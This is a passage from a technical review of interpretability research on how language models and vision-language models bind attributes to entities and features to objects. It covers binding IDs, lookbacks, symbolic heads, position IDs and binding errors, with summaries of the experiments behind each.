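In the Mess3 models, a head's attention depends almost entirely on distance. Many important heads in language models, including induction heads, attend by content instead, so the rule that equal eigenvalues allow two streams to share a head has no simple equivalent for them. Two streams might be able to share a head whenever they need information from the same positions, but the Mess3 experiments do not test this.

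Mess3 can also produce any sequence of its three tokens, while most sequences of words never occur in real text. Piotrowski and colleagues list this difference as a limitation, along with the hierarchical structure of language, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. They add that their predictions for individual heads stop holding if the first layer has many heads. This is a serious restriction because even GPT-2 small has 12 heads in every layer.

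All five processes in the experiments by Shai and colleagues are active at every step. But in language, a feature such as "this is a line of French poetry" is absent from nearly all text. The toy models of attention superposition relied on this kind of sparsity to keep interference low, so data without it cannot show how a model would arrange thousands of rarely used streams.

Space is another difference. Ten dimensions fit easily into a residual stream with 120, so the model has room to keep five subspaces nearly orthogonal. Shai and colleagues argue that large models have an even greater need to factor their representations, since a joint representation of everything in their training data would be impossibly large. This plausible argument supports separate beliefs but doesn't show that they would be orthogonal. If a model tracks more streams than it has dimensions, at least some of their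 subspaces must overlap.

The experiments do not involve binding either, because each process keeps its identity throughout, so its subspace can have a fixed meaning. In a text about two people, separate beliefs about names and jobs would not include which person has which job, just as separate beliefs about the two noisy processes lost the relation between them.

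## How language models tie attributes to entities

When a text mentions several things of the same kind, a model has to record which attribute belongs to which thing. For example, it might read "The coin is in box C, the map is in box F, the ring is in box K and the pen is in box N" and then have to answer "Which box is the map in?"

The answer, "F", has to appear at the end of the question, so an attention head must copy it there. That head's query must match something at "F" that is missing from the other three boxes. It could match the word "map", which an earlier head could have copied to "F", as in the induction mechanism, or it could match an abstract tag that "map" and "F" share.

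### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use abstract tags, which they called binding IDs. The words of the first pair share one tag, the words of the second pair share another, and so on. They suggested that the model simply adds the tag to the content of each word:

$$z_{\text{map}}=f_E(\text{map})+b_E(2),\qquad z_{\text{F}}=f_A(\text{F})+b_A(2)$$

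Here $f$ is the content and $b$ is the tag. $E$ stands for entity (the object) and $A$ for attribute (the box). The tag for pair 2 consists of two vectors, one for the object and one for the box.

Most of the experiments used the model LLaMA-30B and texts that place, for example, one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. The model was asked which city one of them lives in. The swap test was activation patching at a single word, with all the other activations in the text kept fixed. In the boxes example, this would mean replacing the activations at "F" with those at "P" from a text whose second pair is a stamp in box P. If the new activations contain only the letter and the tag for pair 2, the model should answer that the map is in box P. Swapping countries produced the equivalent result, and swapping names also worked as predicted.

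The tag does not seem to be the word's location in the text. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the locations that the attention heads used for two names, without changing the names' own vectors, until the names had swapped places. The model's answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the countries, the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question was about. The tag may still record order, since a vector marked "second pair" keeps that mark when its location changes.

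The averaging test targeted the tags. Researchers cannot observe a tag without its content, but they can estimate the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors for the first country and for the second over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. Since any country could come first or second, the content cancels out and leaves approximately $b_A(2)-b_A(1)$. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

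| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the tags on one side made the model give each person the other's city. Swapping them on both sides restored the original answers, which suggests that the model relies on whether two tags match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

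The tags also work outside the task they come from. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from a task about favourite foods and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes. Without usable tags it was about 30%, close to the 33% expected by chance. Exchanging tags had stronger effects in larger models of the two families they tested, Pythia and LLaMA.

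Language models can also tie attributes to entities without binding IDs. In one multiple-choice task, a model had to track which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Feng and Steinhardt found that it stored the letter directly at the end of the option's text, without a binding ID to link the two. They also speculated that some heads compare binding IDs, but did not identify any.

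### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a similar tag from the start of a text to the answer. They wrote short stories in which two people each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. If the question is instead what Bob believes the cup contains, and he cannot see Carla, the right answer is "unknown". The main results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories in each experiment.

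These tags, called ordering IDs after a term from earlier work, mark whether something is the first or second of its kind. Prakash and colleagues describe the process as follows.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the names and containers hold their ordering IDs. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. Attention copies these IDs to the drinks. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "beer" holds "first person" and "first container" as well as its own ID, "first drink".
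3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the final position also receives "first person" and "first container". They match the copies at "beer", and attention brings back "first drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final position holds "first drink" but not the word. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookup uses this ID to fetch "beer".

Each lookup, called a lookback, requires two copies of a tag, one at the position that holds the information and one at the position where it is used. Induction instead matches on the word itself.

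The best evidence comes from step 4. Suppose one story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the people and containers and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final position from the second story into the first after layer 56, the answer became "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have represented "first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was processing.

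A third lookup appears when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Replacing the activations at this sentence changed the answer only up to about layer 23, while replacing those at the question changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to replace both to change the answer. This would be expected if the sentence and the question hold matching copies of a tag, since replacing only one copy would break the match.

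In both this account and the binding-ID account, the tag does not depend on the particular words, and the model finds the answer by matching tags. This account adds that the last word of a group collects the tags of the other words, and that the first lookup returns another tag instead of the answer. Both accounts rest on texts with only two or three groups. Both sets of experiments changed activations at whole positions or in subspaces, so they show where the tags are but not which heads move them.

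### Three routes to the answer

With two groups, a model only has to distinguish the first from the second. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on texts with up to 20 groups and found three ways the models reach the answer.

The positional route uses the order of the groups, as ordering IDs do. The map is in the second group, so the model retrieves the box from that group. The lexical route uses the word in the question, so the model retrieves the box that has "map" stored with it.

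The reflexive route uses a pointer to the answer itself. This helps with a question like "What is in box F?" when the answer, "map", comes before "F" in the text. Attention only draws on earlier text, so the vector at "map" cannot contain anything about F, and the lexical route fails. But the vector at "F" can hold a pointer to "map". The "F" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the final position, where a head uses it to find "map".

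All three routes normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts that separate them. Suppose the question about the original four boxes is where the pen is, and the right answer is N. A second text puts the map in C, the coin in K, the ring in F and the pen in N, and the question is where the coin is. Just before the model retrieves the answer to the first question, they replaced the vector at the final position with the one from the second text. The model's answer should then differ depending on which route it uses.

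| Route | What the copied vector holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | F |
| Lexical | "coin" | C |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "K" | K |
| No effect | nothing relevant | N |

The model could also have answered K because the copied vector already contained the answer "K". To check this, the researchers used second texts whose answer did not appear in the first text. The model did not give that answer when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The vector therefore held a pointer at the usual layer and the answer itself one layer later.

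How much each of the three routes contributes depends on the position of the group and of the answer within it. With 20 groups, the small model Gemma-2-2b-it relied almost entirely on the positional route for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, this route explained only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items from neighbouring groups. The lexical route was stronger when the answer came last in its group, as in "Which box is the map in?", and the reflexive route when it came first. When the answer was in the middle of a group of three, both contributed.

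The positional route's share in the middle also fell steadily as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20. This fits the results of Prakash and colleagues, because a text with two groups has no middle. Adding filler sentences to the texts with fewer groups changed the pattern only slightly, so text length was not the main cause. When the researchers put a lot of filler between 20 groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical route weakened and the positional route became less precise for early groups. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

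They summarised the three routes in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_L\,[i=i_L]+w_R\,[i=i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three routes point to. Each bracket is 1 for its own group and 0 for the rest, so the lexical and reflexive routes each add to the score of a single group. The positional route adds a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position and is greatest in the middle. If the route points to group 10, for example, groups 9 and 11 also get a higher score. The weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ also depend on the position.

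The formula's agreement with Gemma-2-2b-it averaged 0.95, where 1 means identical probabilities. A model that put all its probability on the group at the positional index scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. This comparison makes the positional route look worse than it is, because a model that is always certain scores badly whenever it is slightly off. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer was in its group. The 0.95 is for probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so individual answers may be harder to predict.

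Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention between particular words in a boxes task. When they stopped the final position from attending to the object named in the question ("map", in the example) in layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Some information still got through because the next word could attend to "map" and pass the information on. When they blocked that connection too, accuracy fell to 6%. So nearly all the information needed at the final position comes from "map" in the question, either directly or through the next word.

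They then blocked some of the attention from the word in the question. For questions such as "What is in box F?", stopping "F" from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions such as "Which box is the map in?", accuracy was still 86% when "map" could not attend to the right box in any layer. This fits the difference between the routes, because the lexical route uses only the word itself, while the reflexive route must first retrieve a pointer.

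### Heads that handle roles

The evidence so far comes from activations at particular positions. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads themselves, in Llama3-70B. Their task requires binding words to roles. The model sees two examples of a pattern, such as "coin map coin" and "ring pen ring", and then has to complete "lamp cup". This pattern is ABA, so the answer is "lamp". If the examples follow ABB, as in "coin map map", the answer is "cup". The words were random, so the model could not use their meanings. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

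Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of heads, which work one after another.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work at the third word of each example. They attend to the earlier word that matches it and bring back that word's place in the example. The second "coin" gets the mark "same as the first word", which makes it an A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the final position. They attend to the third word of each example and predict the role that should come next.
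3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, also work at the final position. They attend to the word that has this role in the incomplete example and copy it to the output.

To find the heads that carry roles, Yang and colleagues used pairs of texts with the same answer. One contains "coin map coin" and ends with "lamp cup", and the other contains "map coin coin" and ends with "cup lamp". The first follows the pattern ABA and the second ABB, so the answer to both is "lamp". Copying a head's output from the second text to the first should change the first text's answer to "cup" if the output contains the role B, but leave it unchanged if the output contains the word "lamp".

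They scored each head by how far it shifted the model towards the predicted new answer:

$$s=(\ell^{\text{new}}_{\text{after}}-\ell^{\text{old}}_{\text{after}})-(\ell^{\text{new}}_{\text{before}}-\ell^{\text{old}}_{\text{before}})$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for a word. If "lamp" leads by 4 before the change and "cup" leads by 1 after it, $s$ is 1 − (−4) = 5. The heads with high scores at the third word of each example were the symbol abstraction heads, and those with high scores at the final position were the symbolic induction heads. To find the retrieval heads, they used two texts with the same pattern but with "lamp" and "cup" in opposite order in the last example. Copying the outputs of these heads at the final position changed the word that the model chose.

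Yang and colleagues also removed the heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. The three kinds consisted largely of different heads, and the scores for symbolic induction barely correlated with those for ordinary induction (r = 0.13).

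The heads clearly divide the work by stage, but this doesn't show that each head has only one function, because every test used the same kind of puzzle. Most of the symbolic induction heads also produce function vectors, which are task summaries that models use on other problems too. The roles were not fully abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of heads still contained some information about the particular words.

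### The same task in small networks

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on a similar task, in which one complete example was followed by two words to extend. Three heads in one early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads. The models appeared to apply the pattern through a rotation in the residual stream, and they did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads.

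A two-dimensional example shows how a rotation can select the output word. Suppose the final position holds "lamp" along the horizontal direction and "cup" along the vertical direction, and the output layer reads only the vertical one. If the pattern is ABB, the model doesn't rotate the vector and outputs "cup". If the pattern is ABA, it rotates the vector a quarter turn, which moves "lamp" to the vertical direction and makes it the output. The symbol abstraction heads supply the information about the pattern, but no later head has to copy the word from an earlier position.

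Li and Webb supported this with linear probes trained on one pattern and tested on the other. In the first five layers, the probes identified a word's role perfectly under the new pattern. From the eighth layer on, they identified the right answer instead. The vectors also moved along an arc from one layer to the next. These results show that the code at the final position changes from roles to answers, and are consistent with a rotation. This evidence is weaker than the causal evidence for the heads in Llama3-70B, because Li and Webb did not change the rotation to test its effect on the answer.

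Li and Webb's main measure, the flip rate, resembles the averaging test for binding IDs. They calculated the average vector at the third word for each pattern, then in every layer subtracted one average and added the other. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model then gave the answer for the opposite pattern. A high rate means that the model represents the pattern similarly whatever the words are, which Li and Webb call a signature of symbolic computation. The table shows the rate when the models first reached 95% accuracy.

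| Words in vocabulary | Number of patterns | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 to 10,000 | 2 | close to 100% |

Models with small vocabularies could solve the task without the signature, probably by using statistics about individual words. More patterns made such shortcuts less useful. Li and Webb also made shortcuts more useful by letting some words appear only as A and others only as B during training, then reversed these roles in the test. As the share of such words rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, although the models still did well on ordinary test examples.

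The diversity of the data had a large effect, but the length of training also mattered. With 50 or 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the model had learned the task. A much smaller transformer, with two layers of two heads each, had a flip rate of 96% with only 50 words, while the larger one had a rate of 0% at the same level of accuracy. Li and Webb think the small model lacks the capacity for the shortcut. The size of the network therefore matters too, even if the particular features of transformers matter less.

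### Binding without attention

Li and Webb tested those features by removing them. Giving each position its own feedforward weights, or using the same vector for queries, keys and values, left the flip rate at 100%. Replacing the dot product between queries and keys with a small network lowered it to about 90%. They then trained a multilayer perceptron, which has feedforward layers but no attention. With 10,000 words, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

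They repeated the comparison on a task much closer to the boxes example. The input lists two pairs and then names one member, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the answer is "tall". This time, the intervention swapped the average vectors for "the question is about the first pair" and "the question is about the second pair". The transformer and the multilayer perceptron both had flip rates of 100%, though the transformer's rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five words and at or near 100% with all the larger ones.

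Attention is therefore not necessary for binding in general. But these networks had an easier problem than a language model does. The multilayer perceptron received all the words side by side, each in its own fixed place in the input, so the pairs never merged into one sum. Only four or five places mattered, so it could learn to compare the last word with the first and third using weights reserved for those places. If the relevant pair could be anywhere among thousands of words, the perceptron would need separate weights for each possible place, whereas an attention head uses the same weights at every position.

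A transformer needs attention because its feedforward blocks cannot move information between positions, and the blocking experiments show how much depends on it. But the multilayer perceptron shows that a network can have binding tags without anything like attention. This weakens comparisons with the brain, since finding similar tags in a transformer and in human memory would not show that both use the same mechanism to create or match them. The flip rate shows that the multilayer perceptron represents the pattern or pair in a consistent way, but how it uses this to find the answer is an open question.

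### Same heads, different tags

With tags, a single head with fixed weights can retrieve F for a question about the map and K for a question about the ring, because its query contains a different tag in each case. If each pair had its own head instead, a text with 20 pairs would need 20 heads, and the model would have to reassign them for every text.

The most direct evidence comes from Li and Webb's transformer for the pairs task. Two heads in the first layer had most of the effect on which pair the model selected. Their outputs were similar for questions about the same pair and different for questions about different pairs, so the same two heads carried both tags. Retrieval involved heads spread over five later layers. In Llama3-70B, the ten strongest retrieval heads attended, on average, to the first word of the incomplete example under ABA and to the second under ABB. The average could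 include heads that handle only one pattern, but the result is consistent with a shared set of heads whose target changes with the role.

The tags place all the pairs in one subspace, at different positions, rather than giving each pair its own. When Feng and Steinhardt made new tags by combining existing ones, many of them worked, as long as the two tags used in a text were far enough apart in that subspace. When the tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. Sharing a subspace may also explain why the positional route becomes unreliable with many groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that vectors from the middle groups overlapped more as the number of groups increased, while the first and last groups were still easy to tell apart.

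Models do separate the tag from the content. A model can change the tag on "F" without changing the letter, much as the position signal in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit has little to do with the name. Different heads may also serve different routes, since the reflexive signal appears in earlier layers of Gemma-2-2b-it than the positional and lexical signals do. Testing this would require removing individual heads and comparing the damage across routes and across pairs, which none of these experiments did.

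## How vision-language models tie features to objects

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. A language model then takes these vectors as input, along with the words of the question. The model has to match each colour to the right shape and, because an object often covers several patches, work out which patches belong together.

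If a vision-language model has the binding problem that Treisman described in human vision, extra objects should reduce its accuracy only a little when a single feature identifies the target, but a lot when the target shares its features with other objects. The model should also report objects that combine features from different parts of the image, as people do in illusory conjunctions. These predictions could easily be false, since a model might instead overlook small objects whatever their features.

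### Visual search and counting

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic test of these predictions. They showed GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 images with 4 to 50 distractors and asked whether a target was present. In the easy condition, the target was a green circle among red circles. In the hard condition, it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it.

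All four models made no errors in the easy condition, regardless of the number of distractors. In the hard condition, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects rose. The pattern was the same for images of three-dimensional spheres and cubes.

This closely resembles Treisman and Gelade's results, although Campbell and colleagues measured accuracy instead of search time. However, the easy condition required only telling colours apart, while the hard condition also required telling an L from a T. Campbell and colleagues did not include a search by shape alone, which would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from difficulty recognising small letters.

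They also tested counting, because people can reliably judge the number of objects at a glance only up to about four to six. The models counted up to five objects very accurately, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six onwards. Models that generate images from text had a similar limit when asked for a specific number of animals or foods.

The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects with similar representations. But identical objects cannot produce illusory conjunctions, since swapping the colours of two red circles changes nothing. The models also had to describe each object before giving the total, and they may lose their place more easily in a list that keeps repeating "red circle". The counting results therefore suggest that models have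 trouble keeping similar objects apart, but provide little evidence about whether they attach colours to the wrong shapes.

### Feature triplets

To test for that kind of error, Campbell and colleagues counted the feature triplets in each image. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. In their example of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, the first two objects share a colour and the last two share a shape. If the model combines the colour of the yellow triangle with the shape of the green X, it reports a yellow X that is not in the image.

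In an image without duplicates, each triplet has one object in the middle that shares its colour with one neighbour and its shape with the other. The number of triplets is therefore

$$N=\sum_i (c_i-1)(s_i-1)$$

where $c_i$ is the number of objects with the same colour as object $i$, including itself, and $s_i$ is the number with the same shape. In the example, the green triangle contributes 1 × 1 and the other two objects contribute nothing, so there is one triplet. Nine objects that combine three colours with three shapes make 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets, while nine objects with nine colours and nine shapes make none.

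Campbell and colleagues asked the same four models to list every object in images with 8 to 15 objects. The models' errors increased with the number of triplets as well as the number of objects. Image generators also made more errors when the prompt described a scene with more triplets. So the number of objects cannot explain all the errors. But Campbell and colleagues scored the models' lists by how much they differed from the correct ones. That score includes omitted objects as well as wrong combinations, so it does not show how many errors were illusory conjunctions.

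The result also helps to narrow down what goes wrong. If a model kept only a tally of the features in the image, its tally for the triplet above would be two greens, one yellow, one X and two triangles. That fits only the real scene and one with a yellow X and two green triangles. The tally for a green X, a yellow triangle and a red circle, which share no features, would fit six scenes. A model that had lost all binding information should therefore do worse when objects share no features, but Campbell and colleagues found the opposite. Their result makes more sense if the model still has separate information about each object but uses features to look it up. "Green" would then match one object when no features are shared, but two objects in the triplet.

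### Binding information in image encoders

Measurements of image encoders support this interpretation. Huang and colleagues applied their measure of binding information to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that produces one vector for each image patch and one summary vector for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 objects made from six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. Before seeing an image, an observer would have 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects it contained, but only 7.0 bits about which features.

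Huang and colleagues trained probes to detect each feature and each object. The table gives results for the best probe they tried on each kind of vector. "Errors avoided" compares the probe with always guessing the more common answer.

| | Summary vector | All patch vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors avoided, features | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Errors avoided, objects | 64.4% | 96.8% |
| Binding information | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 36.8 bits (92.2%) |
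| Binding information beyond features | 13.9 bits (42.4%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The summary vector is almost as good as the patch vectors for detecting which features are present, but much worse for detecting which features belong to the same object. Patch vectors represent objects separately by location, and the probe could use attention to select the right location. When an object was in the image, the probe's highest attention weight was almost always on one of that object's patches.

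The summary vector still contains some binding information. A linear probe recovered only 0.8% of the information beyond features, while a probe that could multiply pairs of numbers recovered 37.9%. Huang and colleagues then restricted the second probe to the same colour weights for every red object and the same shape weights for every square, and its loss rose by only 2.4 bits. Much of the binding information therefore seems to consist of products of colour and shape, as in Smolensky's tensor product.

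They also compared DINOv2 with CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. This time, they combined each encoder's summary vector with the average of its patch vectors. On images with seven colours and seven shapes, the combined vector held 41.8% of the binding information beyond features for DINOv2 and 47.7% for CLIP. A CLIP model that takes larger images reached 56.4%. On two sets of photographs, all three encoders scored between 39.9% and 47.0%, and DINOv2 scored highest on one set. Binding was harder when objects hid one another. In computer-generated scenes, DINOv2's share rose from 45.0% to 58.7% as a higher camera reduced the overlap between objects.

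Vision-language models usually pass all the patch vectors to the language model, not just the summary. Binding errors may therefore arise mainly when the language model processes them, rather than because the encoder has lost the information. This is an inference from one encoder, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use everything a probe can find.

### Position IDs

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the model Qwen2-VL-7B uses binding tags when it processes image patches. They call these tags position IDs because they represent where an object is. A longer version of the paper, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), extended the analysis to seven models.

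In the main task, the model sees an image and completes a description that leaves out one object. For example, the image might show an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, with the prompt "There is an orange triangle and a". Three kinds of heads produce the answer in Qwen2-VL.

1. **ID retrieval heads**, mainly in layers 12 to 16, work at the words "orange triangle". They use the features in the description to find the object in the image and bring back its position ID, "left".
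2. **ID selection heads**, in layers 18 and 19, work at the final word of the prompt. They use the IDs of the objects already described to choose the ID of the missing one, "right".
3. **Feature retrieval heads**, in layers 20 to 27, use this ID as a query. It matches the keys of the patches on the right, and the heads copy the features "purple" and "triangle" from there.

To find the heads that handle position, Assouel and colleagues used a second image in which the two triangles had swapped places. They copied the output of one head at a time from the second image to the first. If an ID retrieval head's output contains "right" instead of "left", the model should treat the left triangle as still missing and answer "orange" again. Copying an ID selection head's output at the final word should have the same effect. To find the feature retrieval heads, they kept the original positions but made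 the missing triangle pink, so copying a feature retrieval head's output should change the answer to "pink".

The 2025 version tested the tags more directly by swapping them. Assouel and colleagues showed the model four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one shape. They estimated the difference between the tags for positions A and B by averaging the difference between the keys over many images:

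$$D_{A\to B}=\text{average}(k_B-k_A)$$

Averaging cancels out the features and leaves the difference due to position, as in Feng and Steinhardt's test for text. Adding this difference to the keys at A and subtracting it from the keys at B should swap the two tags without moving either object's features. When Assouel and colleagues did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the colour of the wrong object, as predicted, in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. Swapping the keys only in earlier layers had much less effect.

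Position IDs also appear in more realistic images. The 2026 version used computer-generated scenes of two coloured animals against backgrounds such as a beach or a museum. Editing the IDs switched the answer to the other animal more than 79% of the time for each of the three kinds of heads in every model. These are the best results across a range of intervention strengths and numbers of heads, so a setting chosen in advance might work less well.

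In the Qwen models, position IDs mostly encode an object's position relative to the other objects rather than its position in the image as a whole. This tendency was weaker in the LLaVA models. Position IDs also carry over to other tasks. Assouel and colleagues took position IDs from the description task and added them while the models answered questions such as which colour is directly left of a given object. This improved accuracy in the five models that still had room for improvement.

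Different heads handle different stages rather than different objects, as with the heads that handle roles in Llama3-70B. The same feature retrieval heads can read the left or the right object, depending on the tag in the query.

### How shared features weaken the tags

Assouel and colleagues tested whether the tags become less clear in images that tend to cause binding errors. In their low-variety images, the nine objects covered every combination of three colours and three shapes, which makes 36 feature triplets. In the high-variety images, all nine objects had different colours and shapes, so there were no triplets.

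The low-variety images gave weaker position signals, both at the words describing each object and at the final word. This fits the order of the steps, because an ID retrieval head has to find the orange triangle by its features, and its query will partly match every other orange object and every other triangle. It may then retrieve a mixture of several positions.

In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues also tried to repair the tags. At the final word in layer 18, they replaced the whole residual stream with an average from high-variety images in which the missing object was in the same place. The table shows how often the model then identified the missing object.

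| Grid | High variety | Low variety | Low variety, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair closed about half of the gap in both grids, which is causal evidence that unclear tags contribute to the errors. The other half could come from the later step, if the model fails to retrieve the right features even when the tag is clear. In the larger grid, the model also missed 21% of the objects in high-variety images, so having many objects is a problem even when few of them share features.

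### Attention to the wrong objects

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for interference in the attention of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first checked how the model represents single objects. If it combines a code for red with a code for T, its vector for a red T should partly resemble its vectors for other red objects and other Ts. If each combination has its own unrelated code, the vector should resemble only those for other red Ts.

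The similarities between the model's vectors correlated at 0.93 with the pattern for shared codes and at 0.63 with the pattern for separate codes. If sharing one feature counts as half similarity, the two ideal patterns for the 16 objects in this test also correlate at 0.63 with each other. This overlap alone explains the model's correlation with the separate-code pattern, so the result is close to what a purely shared code would produce.

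In the search test, each image contained 50 objects. One was the target, and the rest were distractors, divided about equally among those with the target's colour, its shape or neither. The model attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to the others, as would be expected if the query for "green T" partly matches the keys of red Ts and green Ls. This shows that attention goes to the objects most likely to cause binding errors, but the researchers did not change this attention to test how many errors it caused.

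### Pointing to one object at a time

People can avoid this interference by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether a model could avoid it by pointing to objects in turn. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give only the final answer, and another to write each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, one object at a time until it could answer. The coordinates put a location into the text before the model names the features there.

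For visual search, both copies trained on 2,000 images, each with 50 objects and at most one target. Both were almost perfect on new images with a single target. When Haputhanthri and colleagues tested them on images with 2 to 50 targets, only the copy that pointed remained accurate. More targets should make the task easier, so the other copy had probably learned a pattern in the training images instead of how to search.

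For counting, the training images contained 6 to 10 objects and the hardest test images contained 11 to 15. On those hardest images, the copy that gave only the answer fell to 0%, while the copy that pointed still did well. The zero probably exaggerates the difference in binding, because the answer-only copy had never seen an answer above 10 in training and may have learned not to give one. Pointing also helped with larger numbers on photographs, but there both copies struggled even with the numbers they had trained on.

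Writing the coordinates before the description gave better results than writing them after it or replacing them with dots, so a longer answer alone does not explain the improvement. After training, the model also attended much less to distractors and more to the target.

Haputhanthri and colleagues analysed Molmo-7B, a model trained to point at objects by writing their coordinates. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention centred on the object at that location, most accurately in layer 19. Its training had not directly rewarded this. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, the coordinates tended to change too. This effect was also strongest in layer 19 and came from a small group of heads, which the researchers call search heads.

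Replacing the attention map with one from later in the sequence made the model continue from the later object and skip those in between. Using a map from earlier in the sequence made the model return to where it had been rather than count again from the earlier point, so it must keep some record of which objects it has already counted. Similar heads exist in Qwen2.5-VL, and preventing even a few of them from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy, while doing the same to random heads had little effect.

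Campbell and colleagues had reduced interference in a simpler way, by splitting an image of three pairs of objects into three separate images. GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% in listing all the features and from 91% to 99% on an analogy between the pairs. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed the features perfectly from the single image but solved only 56% of the analogies, and splitting the image raised this to 60%. Binding errors therefore do not explain every failure on images with several objects.

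### How close the comparison with human vision is

Different mechanisms could produce these similar errors. Campbell and colleagues argue that interference implies a compositional code, in which all red objects share a representation of red, because a separate code for every combination of features would prevent interference. Any system that uses a compositional code and looks up objects by their features could confuse a red square with a red circle, whether it is a brain, a transformer or something else. The errors are also weak evidence for a compositional code, since a system with a separate code for each combination could make the same mistakes if similar objects had similar codes. Haputhanthri and colleagues' measurements of the vectors are better evidence of whether the code is compositional.

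The role of location is a closer match, because in Treisman's theory, location also connects features. Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs to psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's visual indexes, which point to objects without describing them. But engineers give transformers the position of every patch, so spatial tags are not very surprising. The grouping of patches into objects and the three-stage lookup are more informative, because nobody built them in.

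The largest difference is in how the two systems process objects one after another. A person can move attention around a scene without saying anything, whereas a transformer has no built-in way to select one object, finish with it and move to the next within a single pass. Pointing gets around this by writing each object's coordinates as text. Each new token requires another pass, and the coordinates already written can guide attention in that pass. The search heads direct attention within a pass, but the model relies on the text it has generated to move from one object to the next.

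This also complicates the comparison with people who have to answer quickly. Campbell and colleagues told the models to describe every object before answering the search and counting questions, which gave them many passes to examine the image, but the models still made errors like those of hurried people. Processing objects in sequence may therefore help only if the model first selects a location, as the results with dots in place of coordinates also suggest.

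### Results from newer models

The 2024 results come from commercial models that newer ones have since replaced, so they don't measure what the best models can do in 2026. The 2026 experiments described here used open models released before 2026, mostly with 3 to 13 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internal activations to study its heads. None of these experiments repeated Campbell and colleagues' tests on a leading 2026 model, so they do not show how much of the problem remains.

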